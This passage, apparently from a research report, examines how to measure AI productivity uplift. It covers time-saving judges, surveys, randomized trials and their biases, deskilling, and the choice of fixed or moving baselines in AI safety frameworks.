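The ranking still holds if we measure the uplift in value by time, meaning how many times longer an engineer without AI would have to work to produce something worth as much as the new tasks. The answer is still 1.41, because taking a square root changes how much each output is worth but not their order. Cunningham and Whitfill define the uplift in both ways and show that the two definitions give the same figure when doubling output doubles its worth. They also prove a version of the ranking in hours saved, which assumes that an extra hour of free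 time is always worth the same instead of making the assumption about doubling. The reply to Ord is therefore sound for uplift measured in time. A firm that measures value in profit, or a laboratory that measures it in published papers, can't rely on the ranking without checking its returns to extra work.

The assumption that people divide their time well is harder to defend. People in Yu and colleagues' experiments often chose a chatbot for sums they could have done faster without it. The programmers in METR's early-2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. METR warns in its note that people divide their time according to how much they believe AI helps, and may also use it on unsuitable tasks to learn what it can do. If they move enough time to tasks where AI helps less than they think, the uplift on new tasks can fall below the uplift on old ones.

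### Tasks worth doing only because they are cheap

Cunningham and Whitfill call a task that someone does only because AI has made it much quicker a "Cadillac task". The name comes from *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, an earlier draft by Cunningham (2026), which compares AI less to a price cut on every car than to a Cadillac for the price of a Toyota. One of the two began building apps for his own use once a model could produce a working one at the first attempt. Each app would previously have taken months, but he had been doing almost no programming of this kind, and they judge that the change added only modestly to what he produces.

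Suppose a programmer has ideas for five small apps, each of which would take 40 hours to build by hand or one hour with AI. The programmer would give up at most 12, 6, 4, 2 and 1.5 hours of free time to have them, or 25.5 hours in all, and so builds all five with AI but none without it.

| Measure | Calculation | Hours gained |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved on old tasks | 0 apps × 39 | 0 |
| Value | 25.5 − 5 | 20.5 |
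| Time saved on new tasks | 5 apps × 39 | 195 |

An estimate based on the new tasks overstates the gain almost tenfold, and would overstate it more if the apps had been harder to build by hand. An estimate based on the old tasks includes none of the gain.

The programmer chose not to spend 40 hours building the app by hand but did spend one hour building it with AI, so the app was worth somewhere between one and 40 hours of work to them. If it was worth close to 40, the benefit was large. The economists' inference that such tasks had little value is reasonable for a hobby project that someone could have done and chose not to, but much weaker for people who lacked the skill. Someone who can't program could not have built the app in any number of hours, so their uplift on new tasks can't be calculated, and a researcher can only ask what the app is worth to them.

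Cunningham suggests ways to narrow the range. Researchers could ask people to list their tasks and mark the ones they would do without AI. They could also add a delay before each use of AI, for instance by making people solve puzzles for five minutes, and see which tasks people drop. If the programmer still builds an app after a three-hour wait, the app must be worth at least four hours of the programmer's time.

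Assessors who can't observe what the help is worth often estimate the overall gain from how much AI speeds up certain tasks and the share of time those tasks take. Cunningham calculated how much a person's output would rise if AI let them work five times as fast on tasks that take 10% of their time. The answer depends on how easily more of this work can replace the person's other work, and on whether the tasks take 10% of their time before or after AI speeds them up.

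| Can the faster work replace other work? | Gain if the share was 10% before AI | Gain if the share is 10% with AI |
|---|---|---|
| No, the person needs both in fixed proportions | 8.7% | 40% |
| Partly, so the time shares stay constant | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Readily | 40% | 8.7% |

The reversal between the columns comes from how much time the person spent on the work before AI. If the work readily replaces other work, someone who now spends 10% of their time on it spent only about 2% before, so there was little for AI to speed up. If the person needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions, the same 10% now would mean about 36% before, and AI has freed a large part of their day.

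Cunningham thinks AI mostly speeds up work that easily replaces other work. He gives the example of spending five minutes a day using ChatGPT for literature reviews that would take eight hours by hand. He would seem to be doing 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day, but he would never have spent a whole day on those reviews.

### How a fivefold saving can add little

This distinction matters for Anthropic's widely cited estimate that Claude could raise productivity across the economy by about 17% (Tamkin and McCrory, 2025). Tamkin and McCrory matched conversations with Claude to O*NET, a US government list of the tasks that make up each occupation, and had a model estimate how long the work would take with and without Claude. In METR's summary of their reasoning, people regularly use Claude for tasks that account for about 11% of wages, and using it cuts the time by 80%, making the work five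 times as fast. If the share of time spent on each task stays constant, the gain is about 0.11 × ln(5), or roughly 17% to 18%.

METR thinks the estimate is more likely too high than too low, although O*NET describes old tasks, which might suggest the estimate is a lower limit. Each O*NET task covers many different jobs. "Prepare reports and memos", for example, includes some that Claude can write from supplied material and some that depend on knowledge nobody has written down. Tamkin and McCrory took the saving from conversations about jobs people brought to Claude and applied it to all the jobs under the same task.

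Suppose an office worker spends ten hours a week writing. Before AI, all ten hours go on reports that AI can't speed up. With AI, the worker spends eight hours on reports and two on meeting summaries that would have taken ten hours by hand. The worker has exchanged two hours of reports for the summaries. If the summaries are worth as much as 2.2 hours of reports, the gain is 0.2 hours in ten, or 2%. An observer who saw a fivefold saving on every summary and no change in the hours spent writing might wrongly conclude that all of the worker's writing had become five times as fast.

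Windfall Trust finds METR's examples, translation and memo writing, unconvincing because chatbots can do both from start to finish. There may therefore be little unaided work left within those groups of tasks for people to switch away from. It adds that O*NET's tasks are already narrow. The objection works against those two examples, but it doesn't show that people keep the same mix of work within each group. It also doesn't address a second bias, which Tamkin and McCrory themselves mentioned: people are more likely to open a chatbot for the tasks it speeds up most.

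Cunningham and Whitfill suggest that Cadillac tasks may partly explain why workers report becoming two to ten times as productive while national productivity grows only modestly. Nobody has tested this against other explanations, such as the time firms take to adopt a new technology.

The same difficulty affects counts of finished work. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated how much more research this represents. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, the square-root formula gives √8, or about 2.8 times as much research. The answer barely depends on how readily code can replace other work, because the eightfold increase already reflects how the researchers chose to spend their time. If AI speeds up low-stakes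 code more than important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

These figures assume that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Kwa notes that AI may use more lines to do the same thing. Programmers in METR's early-2025 trial wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa's colleagues at METR also generate code that they would never write by hand, such as code for a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other. He still thinks Anthropic's researchers probably produce over twice as much because of AI. Nate Rush, who co-led the trial, disagrees. He thinks wordier code and low-value code could reduce the real increase in code from 8 times to about 2.5 times. The same formula then gives √2.5, or about 1.6.

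### A language model as the judge of the missing time

For both old and new tasks, we need an estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI. A trial gets this estimate from a control group. METR tried to get it from a language model instead, because trials become more expensive as people become less willing to work without AI.

METR collected 5,305 transcripts from January 2026, in which seven of its technical staff worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. For each person and day, it calculated a time savings factor:

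time savings factor = estimated time without AI ÷ time spent with AI

METR measured the time each person spent with AI by dividing each day into ten-minute windows and counting those in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted once even if the person was directing several agents.

To estimate how long the work would have taken without AI, GPT-4o first summarised what the agent had done, keeping the code changes in full. GPT-5 then judged which requests had succeeded and estimated how long an experienced engineer who already knew the project would need to produce the same results. METR instructed GPT-5 to allow no time for failed or abandoned work or for setting up the agent, and to treat a request as successful if the person moved on to something else without complaining.

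The central estimates of the savings for the seven people ranged from 2.1 to 11.6 times, or from about 1.5 to 13 times allowing for uncertainty. The person with the highest estimate kept an average of 2.3 main agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5.

METR checked the judge against 34 human estimates. Four staff members estimated times for 26 of their own transcripts, and one estimated times for another eight jobs from the finished work alone. The judge's figures were typically within a factor of two or three of the human ones, which is close enough to distinguish a tenfold saving from none, but not a threefold saving from a fivefold one.

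A more serious weakness of the check is that the staff members were also guessing, since none of them redid the work without AI. Agreement between the judge and the staff shows that their guesses are similar, but both could be wrong in the same direction. Researchers could test the judge properly by applying it to jobs from a randomised trial and seeing whether it predicts the difference between the groups, as METR proposes.

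METR's available evidence suggests that the judge's estimates are too long. They exceeded the human estimates in most of the 34 cases. When METR asked several staff at the end of the day how many times faster Claude Code had made them, every answer was below the judge's central estimate. One likely reason is that the judge estimates how long a generic experienced engineer would take, while the staff mostly do work they specialise in. The judge also reads each session separately, so it can count work that the person undid in a later one.

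#### Work that would not otherwise have been done

Even if the judge estimated times perfectly, it would still be timing some tasks the person would not have done without AI. In the session with the largest saving, the person typed two messages asking the agent to evaluate 23 software tools. The judge estimated that this would have taken a human 785 minutes, or about 13 hours, which it counted as a 196-fold time saving. Someone without AI might have tried three of the tools and picked one.

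In an internal survey, Anthropic's staff said they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude. For one METR staff member, such work made up about 47% of the time their work was estimated to take without AI, but this figure comes from only eight pull requests.

Suppose a person works with AI for 10 hours, and the judge estimates that the results would have taken 40 hours without it, a fourfold saving. If 47% of those 40 hours is work the person would never have done without AI, about 21 hours remain. The saving is then 2.1 times if the extra work is worth nothing, and between 2.1 and 4 times if it is worth something. We would therefore learn more by asking whether the person would have done each job anyway than by modestly improving the judge.

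The factor also covers only the hours people spend with the agent. In METR's example, a researcher works four times as fast for four hours and spends the other four in meetings. The day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI instead of eight, so the researcher is 2.5 times as fast over the whole day.

METR treats its figures as a soft upper limit on how much more productive the staff became. But transcripts can show the benefit of running several agents at once, which its earlier trial would have missed because it had programmers do one job at a time. The person with the highest factor often had more than ten terminal windows open and let agents work for hours on separate projects.

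### Asking people how much more they produce

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders, about how much AI had changed their work. The median respondent said AI made them 3 times as fast. METR also asked about value in three ways, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

One of the three questions about value asked people how many months they would have needed without AI "to deliver equally valuable work" to what they delivered in the last month. Another asked how many copies of them, with the same skills and knowledge but no AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The third asked what fraction of their value they would have produced without AI.

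These wordings direct attention to value uplift, whereas asking how long this month's tasks would have taken by hand measures the uplift on new tasks. The difference between the answers fits the ranking in Cunningham and Whitfill's proof, but it is smaller than METR expected. METR expected many cases like that of an academic who spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI makes no difference to the other 36 hours, the week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours by hand, so the academic is 3.9 times as fast because of a website that may hardly matter.

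The answers were also less consistent than they should have been. A person who would have needed two months to match last month's work without AI should say that they would have produced about half its value without AI, but the answers to the two questions differed noticeably. METR also expected the number of copies to be higher than the number of months, because several people lose time coordinating with each other, but it did not clearly find this. Respondents may have answered each question with a general impression of how much AI helps.

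METR reviewed the seven people who estimated their gain at ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. It could see public results of two people's work, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It doubted two others' estimates because their descriptions didn't match what it believed agents could do. A fifth person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this had increased the quantity of that person's work more than its value. It lacked the information to judge the other two.

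METR's own employees gave lower estimates of value than any other group. They may know from the 2025 trial that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up, they may be overcorrecting for it, or their work may suit AI less well.

Another reason for caution is that only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and they may have had stronger views about AI than those who did not.

The survey's median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to the speedup the programmers in METR's trial believed they had that spring. METR takes this as a sign that the survey captured typical beliefs, but the programmers' beliefs were wrong.

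### Beliefs that change with experience

In Active Site's laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues asked two groups doing the same work how useful they thought language models were, first in week 2 and again in week 8. Over that time, people who had only the internet became more convinced that models would have helped them, while people who had the models became less convinced that the models were helping.

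The two groups reported similar levels of frustration and effort, so Hong and colleagues attribute the shift to the models rather than to the difficulty of the work. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for some tasks, but on another they often suggested the wrong materials. On that task, people with models first requested materials sooner than the internet group but asked for the right ones at about the same rate. People working without a model don't see these failures, so they may imagine only the help.

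The trial could not measure how much models helped each individual, so it can't show which beliefs were accurate. But relying on a survey would have given a different answer depending on the week and the group asked. The technical workers who were surveyed use AI and, like the model group, have to imagine working without it, but many of them can remember doing the same job before they had AI, which the laboratory novices cannot.

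Outside experts did not predict the result well either. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their median forecast was that 12% of the internet group would complete the three core tasks, but about 7% did. They also overestimated how useful the models would be. Expert estimates of what people would achieve without a model can therefore be wrong by nearly a factor of two, even when the experts have a full description of what those people will use instead.

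### What people would give up to keep AI

Economists can ask about money instead of time. A person's *willingness to accept* is the smallest payment for which they would give something up. Suppose someone pays £20 a month for a model, and would cancel and go without it only if paid at least £60 a month on top of the £20 saved. The model is then worth £80 a month to them, and the £60 is their consumer surplus, the benefit they get beyond the price.

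This approach handles Cadillac tasks well in principle. The programmer with five apps would ask for what the apps are worth, however long they would have taken to write by hand. The payment would also cover benefits that a measure of speed leaves out, such as less tiring work.

The median respondent to METR's survey said they would sacrifice 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for one month. METR treats this as willingness to accept, but a sacrifice to keep a tool is strictly a willingness to pay. The two can differ because income limits what a person can pay but not what they can ask for.

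If the 29% is a share of one month's pay, it can be compared with the survey's answers about value. If a freelancer's income is proportional to what they produce, and losing AI would cut that income by 29%, they produce about 1.4 times as much with AI as without (1 ÷ 0.71). That matches the lowest of the survey's three median answers.

The match is weak evidence, as METR recognises. Most employees receive the same salary next month whether or not they have AI, and the employer gets most of the value of any extra output. An employee might therefore offer very little for a tool that doubles their output. Another might offer a lot because the tool makes the job more pleasant or because they fear falling behind their colleagues. The calculation also used salaries that Claude Opus 4.6 had estimated from each person's employer and location. Answers varied enormously, and some people offered more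 than their whole estimated salary.

The figure also depends on what people imagined losing. The freelance translator would need £40 a month to make up for losing model A if model B remained available, but £580 a month if every model disappeared. METR asked about AI tools in general, so its 29% should reflect the loss of all of them, but some respondents may have pictured losing only the assistant they use most.

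People may also have made different assumptions about whether others would lose AI too. A translator who alone loses it may lose clients to those who still have it. If all translators lost it, prices might rise and make up for some of the lost output. A person who loses AI for only a month can also postpone the jobs for which they need it most, so multiplying a one-month answer by 12 could understate the loss from a year without it.

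METR suggests asking employers how much they would need to be paid to give up AI, and asking workers about other tools too. If someone would also give up 29% of their salary to keep their calendar software, the figure for AI would look less impressive. METR also suggests taking AI away from some randomly chosen respondents for a month, so that people have a reason to answer carefully. Researchers could then compare the work of those who lost access with that of those who kept it, which would provide the control group the survey lacked.

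## Whether a baseline without AI still exists

Researchers can take AI away from people for a month only if those people agree to it. METR had trouble finding programmers who would agree when it repeated its trial in August 2025. It recruited 57 programmers with a median of ten years' experience, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial. METR collected data on more than 800 tasks from 143 projects, and again chose at random which tasks the programmers could use AI for.

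| Programmers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero, so neither group clearly worked faster with AI. METR believes AI probably did speed programmers up by early 2026, and by more than these figures suggest, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much.

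### The people and tasks that the trial missed

METR distrusts the figures mainly because more programmers refused to take part, as they did not want to do half of their work without AI. The programmers who expected the most from AI were therefore the most likely to be missing. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so programmers gave up less money by refusing.

Between 30% and 50% of the programmers who did take part told METR that they had not submitted certain tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

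Suppose a group of programmers has 100 tasks, each of which would take two hours without AI. They submit 70 to a study, which take 1.9 hours each with AI, and withhold 30 that would take half an hour each with AI. The study would find that AI saves 5% of their time, when the saving across all 100 tasks would be 26%.

| | Tasks | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 70 | 140 | 133 | 5% |
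| Withheld | 30 | 60 | 15 | 75% |
| All | 100 | 200 | 148 | 26% |

The trial measured a saving of 5%, which is correct for the tasks in it. But 45 of the 52 hours that AI saves come from tasks that were never randomized. Recruiting more programmers who behave the same way would only make the researchers more confident in the 5%.

The bias is this large only if programmers can tell which tasks AI will speed up. If the 30 withheld tasks would also have taken 1.9 hours each with AI, the saving on all 100 would be 5% and withholding them would not bias the estimate. The programmers in METR's first trial judged AI's effect on their work poorly, so this possibility is worth checking.

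*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) uses METR's published data to compare tasks by how much time the programmer had predicted AI would save. The actual saving was 12% on tasks with a predicted saving of at least an hour, 5% on the rest, and 6% across the whole sample. The predictions therefore seem somewhat informative, though much less so than in the invented example.

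TFD also roughly estimated how missing data might affect the result. If half of the tasks and half of the programmers were missing, and the missing ones resembled the most favourable cases in the data, the overall saving would be about 20%. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favour AI, including the one-hour cut-off, and gave no margins of error, so the 20% is better treated as a test of how far missing data could move the result than as an estimate of the true saving. Tasks such as the one that would take 20 hours by hand might also be unlike any the programmers submitted.

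The 26% in the invented example also depends on the assumption that the programmers would have done all 100 tasks without AI. If they would have skipped the 30 withheld tasks, AI did not save them 60 hours of work. The 5% would then be the right figure for the tasks they did before they had AI, and the 26% would apply to the tasks they do with it. Some of METR's programmers said that having AI agents had changed the kinds of task they attempted.

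METR had other problems with the data that it considers less severe. A programmer may set an agent to work on one task, spend 40 minutes on something else, and come back to check the result. It is unclear how many of those 40 minutes belong to the first task, and counting all of them makes AI look slow. Some programmers were also less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people gave up on the slowest tasks, the ones they completed without AI would be unusually quick, which would hide part of AI's benefit. Other programmers said that code quality, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed depending on whether AI was allowed.

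METR has considered several new designs. Higher pay and a shorter, more intensive trial might persuade more people to follow the rules. Assigning each programmer to use AI for all tasks or for none would reduce the incentive to withhold particular tasks. But it would drive away more of the people who dislike working without AI, and it would need more participants to detect the same effect. Researchers could also set the task themselves.

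METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November 2026 pilot in which every participant used AI. Participants had eight hours of working time to make a script for training a model run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast (8 ÷ 4.4).

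Nobody in this pilot could withhold a task, and nobody had to give up AI. But the 1.8 figure compares Fable 5 with another model, on a single task that is easy to time. The design doesn't measure how long the work would take without any AI.

### Control groups that use AI anyway

People who agree to work without AI may still use it, which researchers call contamination. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected more cheating in trials of AI than in trials of drugs, because a patient in a control group usually can't get the drug. Someone with a web browser can open a chatbot in seconds. Paskov and colleagues distinguish contamination from spillover, in which a person without AI picks up ideas or methods from someone who has it. Spillover is most likely in classrooms, laboratories and offices, where people in the two groups talk to each other.

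Participants told not to use AI can also break the rule without noticing, by reading a search engine's AI summary or accepting text drafted by a word processor or email program. People stop calling a feature "AI" once they are used to it, so a rule against "using AI" leaves participants to decide whether it covers the grammar checker. The rule in METR's first trial was clearer because it specified which kinds of autocomplete were allowed.

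Contamination makes the two groups more alike, so it shrinks the measured effect, whether that effect is a gain or a loss. If using AI has the same effect on everyone:

measured effect = effect of using AI × (share using it in the AI group − share using it in the control group)

Suppose AI saves 20 minutes on a report, and 90% of the AI group and 30% of the control group use it. The trial measures a saving of 20 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 12 minutes. Researchers who know both shares can divide 12 by the difference, 0.6, to recover the 20. If they wrongly assume nobody in the control group cheated, they will divide by 0.9 and get about 13. The correction also assumes that AI saves everyone the same amount of time, so it fails if the people who cheat are the ones AI helps most.

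Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested several ways to limit contamination:

- lending participants restricted laptops, or blocking AI sites on the network;
- monitoring what the control group uses;
- offering an amnesty after the study, so that people can admit to breaking the rule without losing their payment;
- keeping the groups apart, for instance by scheduling them at different times;
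- rewarding people for following the rules.

Some researchers then remove the rule-breakers from the data, which can create a new bias. People may be more likely to cheat when they are struggling. If so, removing them leaves a control group of people who coped well on their own, while the AI group still includes its strugglers and looks worse by comparison. Researchers can avoid this by keeping everyone in the main analysis and reporting how many people broke the rule.

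Strictly blocking AI gives researchers a clean comparison, but with a way of working that is becoming less common, such as the search without AI summaries in Active Site's trial.

Other researchers avoid having to stop a control group from using AI. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, using those that had not yet adopted a tool as the baseline for those that had. Adopters became more productive at coding, but their output of finished software rose by less, partly because code written with agents took longer to review and needed more revisions.

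Researchers who compare firms that have adopted AI with firms that haven't don't need to persuade anyone not to use it. But the comparison group shrinks as adoption spreads, as happened in the study by He and colleagues, and the firms that hold out longest may be unusual.

Epoch AI asked language models to estimate how long engineers' work would have taken without AI, as METR did with its own staff. Both treat the result as an upper limit on the time saved.

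When a whole organisation uses AI, its own past may be the only baseline left. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

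The estimate of twice the pace varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. The 80% figure is harder to check because METR had to judge what the company would have achieved without AI over the same months, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### What "usual practice" now includes

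A trial can avoid policing AI use in its control group by telling people to work as they usually do, but the baseline then depends on how many of them already use AI. In a Gallup survey from the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% used it daily (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). A year earlier, the figures were 45% and 10% (Kemp, *AI Use at Work Rises*), and 76% of employees in technology and information systems already used AI at work.

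Most US employees still don't use AI on an ordinary working day, at least as far as they notice. Someone who reads the AI summary at the top of a search page may not think to mention it in a survey. A baseline without AI is still realistic for many US jobs, but working without AI is becoming rare among programmers, the group researchers have studied most.

Suppose a model saves 30 minutes a day for someone who has no AI, and no time for someone who already uses an equally good one. Two companies with 100 employees each give the model to everyone. In one company, 16 employees already use AI every day, the same share as in the national survey, and in the other, 80 do.

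| | Already use AI daily | Gain from the model | Average gain over usual practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First company | 16 | 84 people × 30 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Second company | 80 | 20 people × 30 minutes | 6 minutes |

The model is the same in both companies, and so is its benefit to a person who would otherwise have no AI, but a trial in the second company would report a quarter of the gain. Repeating a trial in the same company a few years later could produce the same drop, and a reader might conclude that AI had stopped helping. Researchers whose control group follows usual practice therefore need to record how many people in that group used AI, what they used it for, and which model they used.

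Averages for the whole workforce can't replace that record. In Kemp's 2026 report, frequent users said they spent less time searching and writing, but most saw no change in collaboration or mental effort. A control group could therefore include many AI users if the task is drafting a letter but almost none if it is running a meeting.

### When using AI lowers the unaided baseline

Even someone who willingly gives up AI for a trial may have become worse at working without it, as Nate Rush warned about heavy users. The trial then measures two things at once:

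gain measured today = gain over never having started + skill lost since starting

The left side is the person's result with AI minus their result without it today. Any trial that randomises access can estimate it. To separate the two terms on the right, researchers also need a group they kept from using AI from the start.

Bastani and colleagues (2025) included a group without AI in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. After a maths lesson, some students practised with only their books and notes, some also had an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, and some had a tutor built on GPT-4. The researchers gave the tutor the correct solutions and advice from teachers, and instructed it to offer hints instead of answers. All the students then took an exam without AI.

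| Compared with books and notes | Practice score | Later exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4 chat | +48% | −17% |
| Tutor with safeguards | +127% | About the same |

Practice scores alone would have made both tools look successful. On the exam, students who had practised with the ordinary chat did worse than those who had never had it, apparently because many had asked it for answers. The safeguards largely prevented that harm, but students whose practice scores rose by 127% still showed no clear improvement in what they could do alone.

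If the average student who practised from books scores 100 on the exam, the average student from the chat group scores 83. Suppose that a later exam allows AI and that any student who uses it scores 100. A researcher who tests the chat group with and without AI would find that AI raises their average score from 83 to 100, or by about 20%. But if these students had practised from books, they would have averaged 100 without AI, so the 17-point benefit only makes up for skill they didn't acquire.

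Adults learning at work can have the same problem. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a code library that was new to them. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who could not. The assistant did not make them significantly faster. Participants who kept thinking while using it, for example by asking it to explain the code, tended to learn more than those who left the coding to it.

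Both experiments tested people on new material soon after they first saw it, so they show that AI can stop people from learning. They didn't test whether experienced people lose skills they already have, which is the question that matters for METR's programmers, who have ten years of experience. One of those programmers compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot when used to taking an Uber. That comparison describes someone who is reluctant to work without AI but still able to.

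A trial could keep people off AI for several weeks to separate reluctance and lack of practice from a lasting loss of skill. If they soon regain their old speed, the first day without AI gave a misleading baseline. If they don't, they have probably lost some skill. Using AI can also make people better at working without it, as it did for the support agents who had learned from their assistant.

People who expect to always have AI may not mind losing some unaided skill, much as few people mind being slow at long division. The loss matters more to someone who has to check the model's work, because people who are better at a task are often better at spotting mistakes in it. A programmer who can no longer write a function may also miss the error in one the model wrote, so their results with AI would suffer too.

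### A fixed year or a moving comparison

If people's unaided work, tools and habits all change, researchers who compare results over time have to decide whether the baseline should change too. They can compare every model with what people could do at one date, such as 2021 (a fixed baseline), or compare each model with whatever people were using just before it came out (a moving baseline).

Suppose someone produces 100 units of work a month without AI. A first model raises this to 120, and a second raises it to 150.

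| | Output | Gain over the previous situation | Gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | | |
| First model | 120 | +20% | +20% |
| Second model | 150 | +25% | +50% |

The successive gains multiply, so the total gain is 50% (1.20 × 1.25 = 1.50). Adding 20% and 25% gives only 45%, because it leaves out the 25% gain on the 20 units that the first gain added to the original 100.

Measuring each model only against its predecessor hides the total benefit across releases. This "boiling frog" problem can undermine a safety rule. If a company may release any model that raises people's ability to do something dangerous by no more than 10% over its predecessor, five releases in a row can each pass and together raise that ability by 61%.

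A fixed baseline without AI doesn't show how much each new model adds. Suppose people score 100 without AI, 120 with a first model and 150 with a second. Measured against the fixed baseline, the second model's benefit is 50%, which includes the 20% that people would keep if it never appeared. A regulator that blocked the second model would prevent only the rise from 120 to 150. If a rival's free model already took people to 145, blocking the second model would prevent only the last 5 points.

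In METR's survey of technical workers, the median respondent said that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. By these answers, the gain in 2026 was 100% over having no AI and about 54% over the previous year's tools (2 ÷ 1.3 = 1.54). The second figure is only approximate because it divides one median by another.

A "no AI" baseline can also shift if researchers measure it afresh each time, because people's unaided work may have changed. A fixed baseline has to come from old records, such as the 2021–2024 code counts behind Kwa's estimate for Anthropic, but what was counted may no longer mean the same thing.

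#### The year in OpenAI's safety framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out when a model needs extra safeguards before release, uses a baseline tied to a specific year. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, quotes the threshold for high biological and chemical risk. A model reaches it by giving novices meaningful help to create known threats, "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". ChatGPT came out in 2022, so the baseline excludes help from it and later chatbots. According to the commentary, the wording leaves open whether the model has to help nearly every novice or only one in 10,000.

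The same version treats cyberattacks differently. A model reaches the high threshold if it removes "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks. The threshold gives no date for "existing," so the baseline moves as attackers get better tools. The critical threshold for cyberattacks needs no baseline, because it depends on what the model can do by itself, whatever other tools attackers have. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that GPT-6 Astra meets it because, with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

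OpenAI was still applying the framework when it published that assessment on 1 September 2026, although *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) had reported in August that the company was revising it. If a new version changed the baseline year from 2021 to 2025, the help novices could already get from the models of 2025 would no longer count towards the threshold. A new model could then stay below the threshold even if it left novices more capable than they had ever been.

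Testing against 2021 is difficult, however, because nobody can give a control group the internet of that year. A group that searches today's web with AI blocked, as Active Site's did, still has access to the videos and articles published since, including pages written with help from language models. The control group may therefore do better than people could have done in 2021, which would make the model's contribution look too small.

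Researchers can get some of the advantages of both baselines by including one old model in every new experiment. METR could use Opus 4.6 again in its next trial on the same task, alongside Fable 5 and its successor. The results would show what the successor adds over Fable 5 and how both compare with Opus 4.6. This works only while Anthropic keeps Opus 4.6 available and the task stays out of the newer models' training data.
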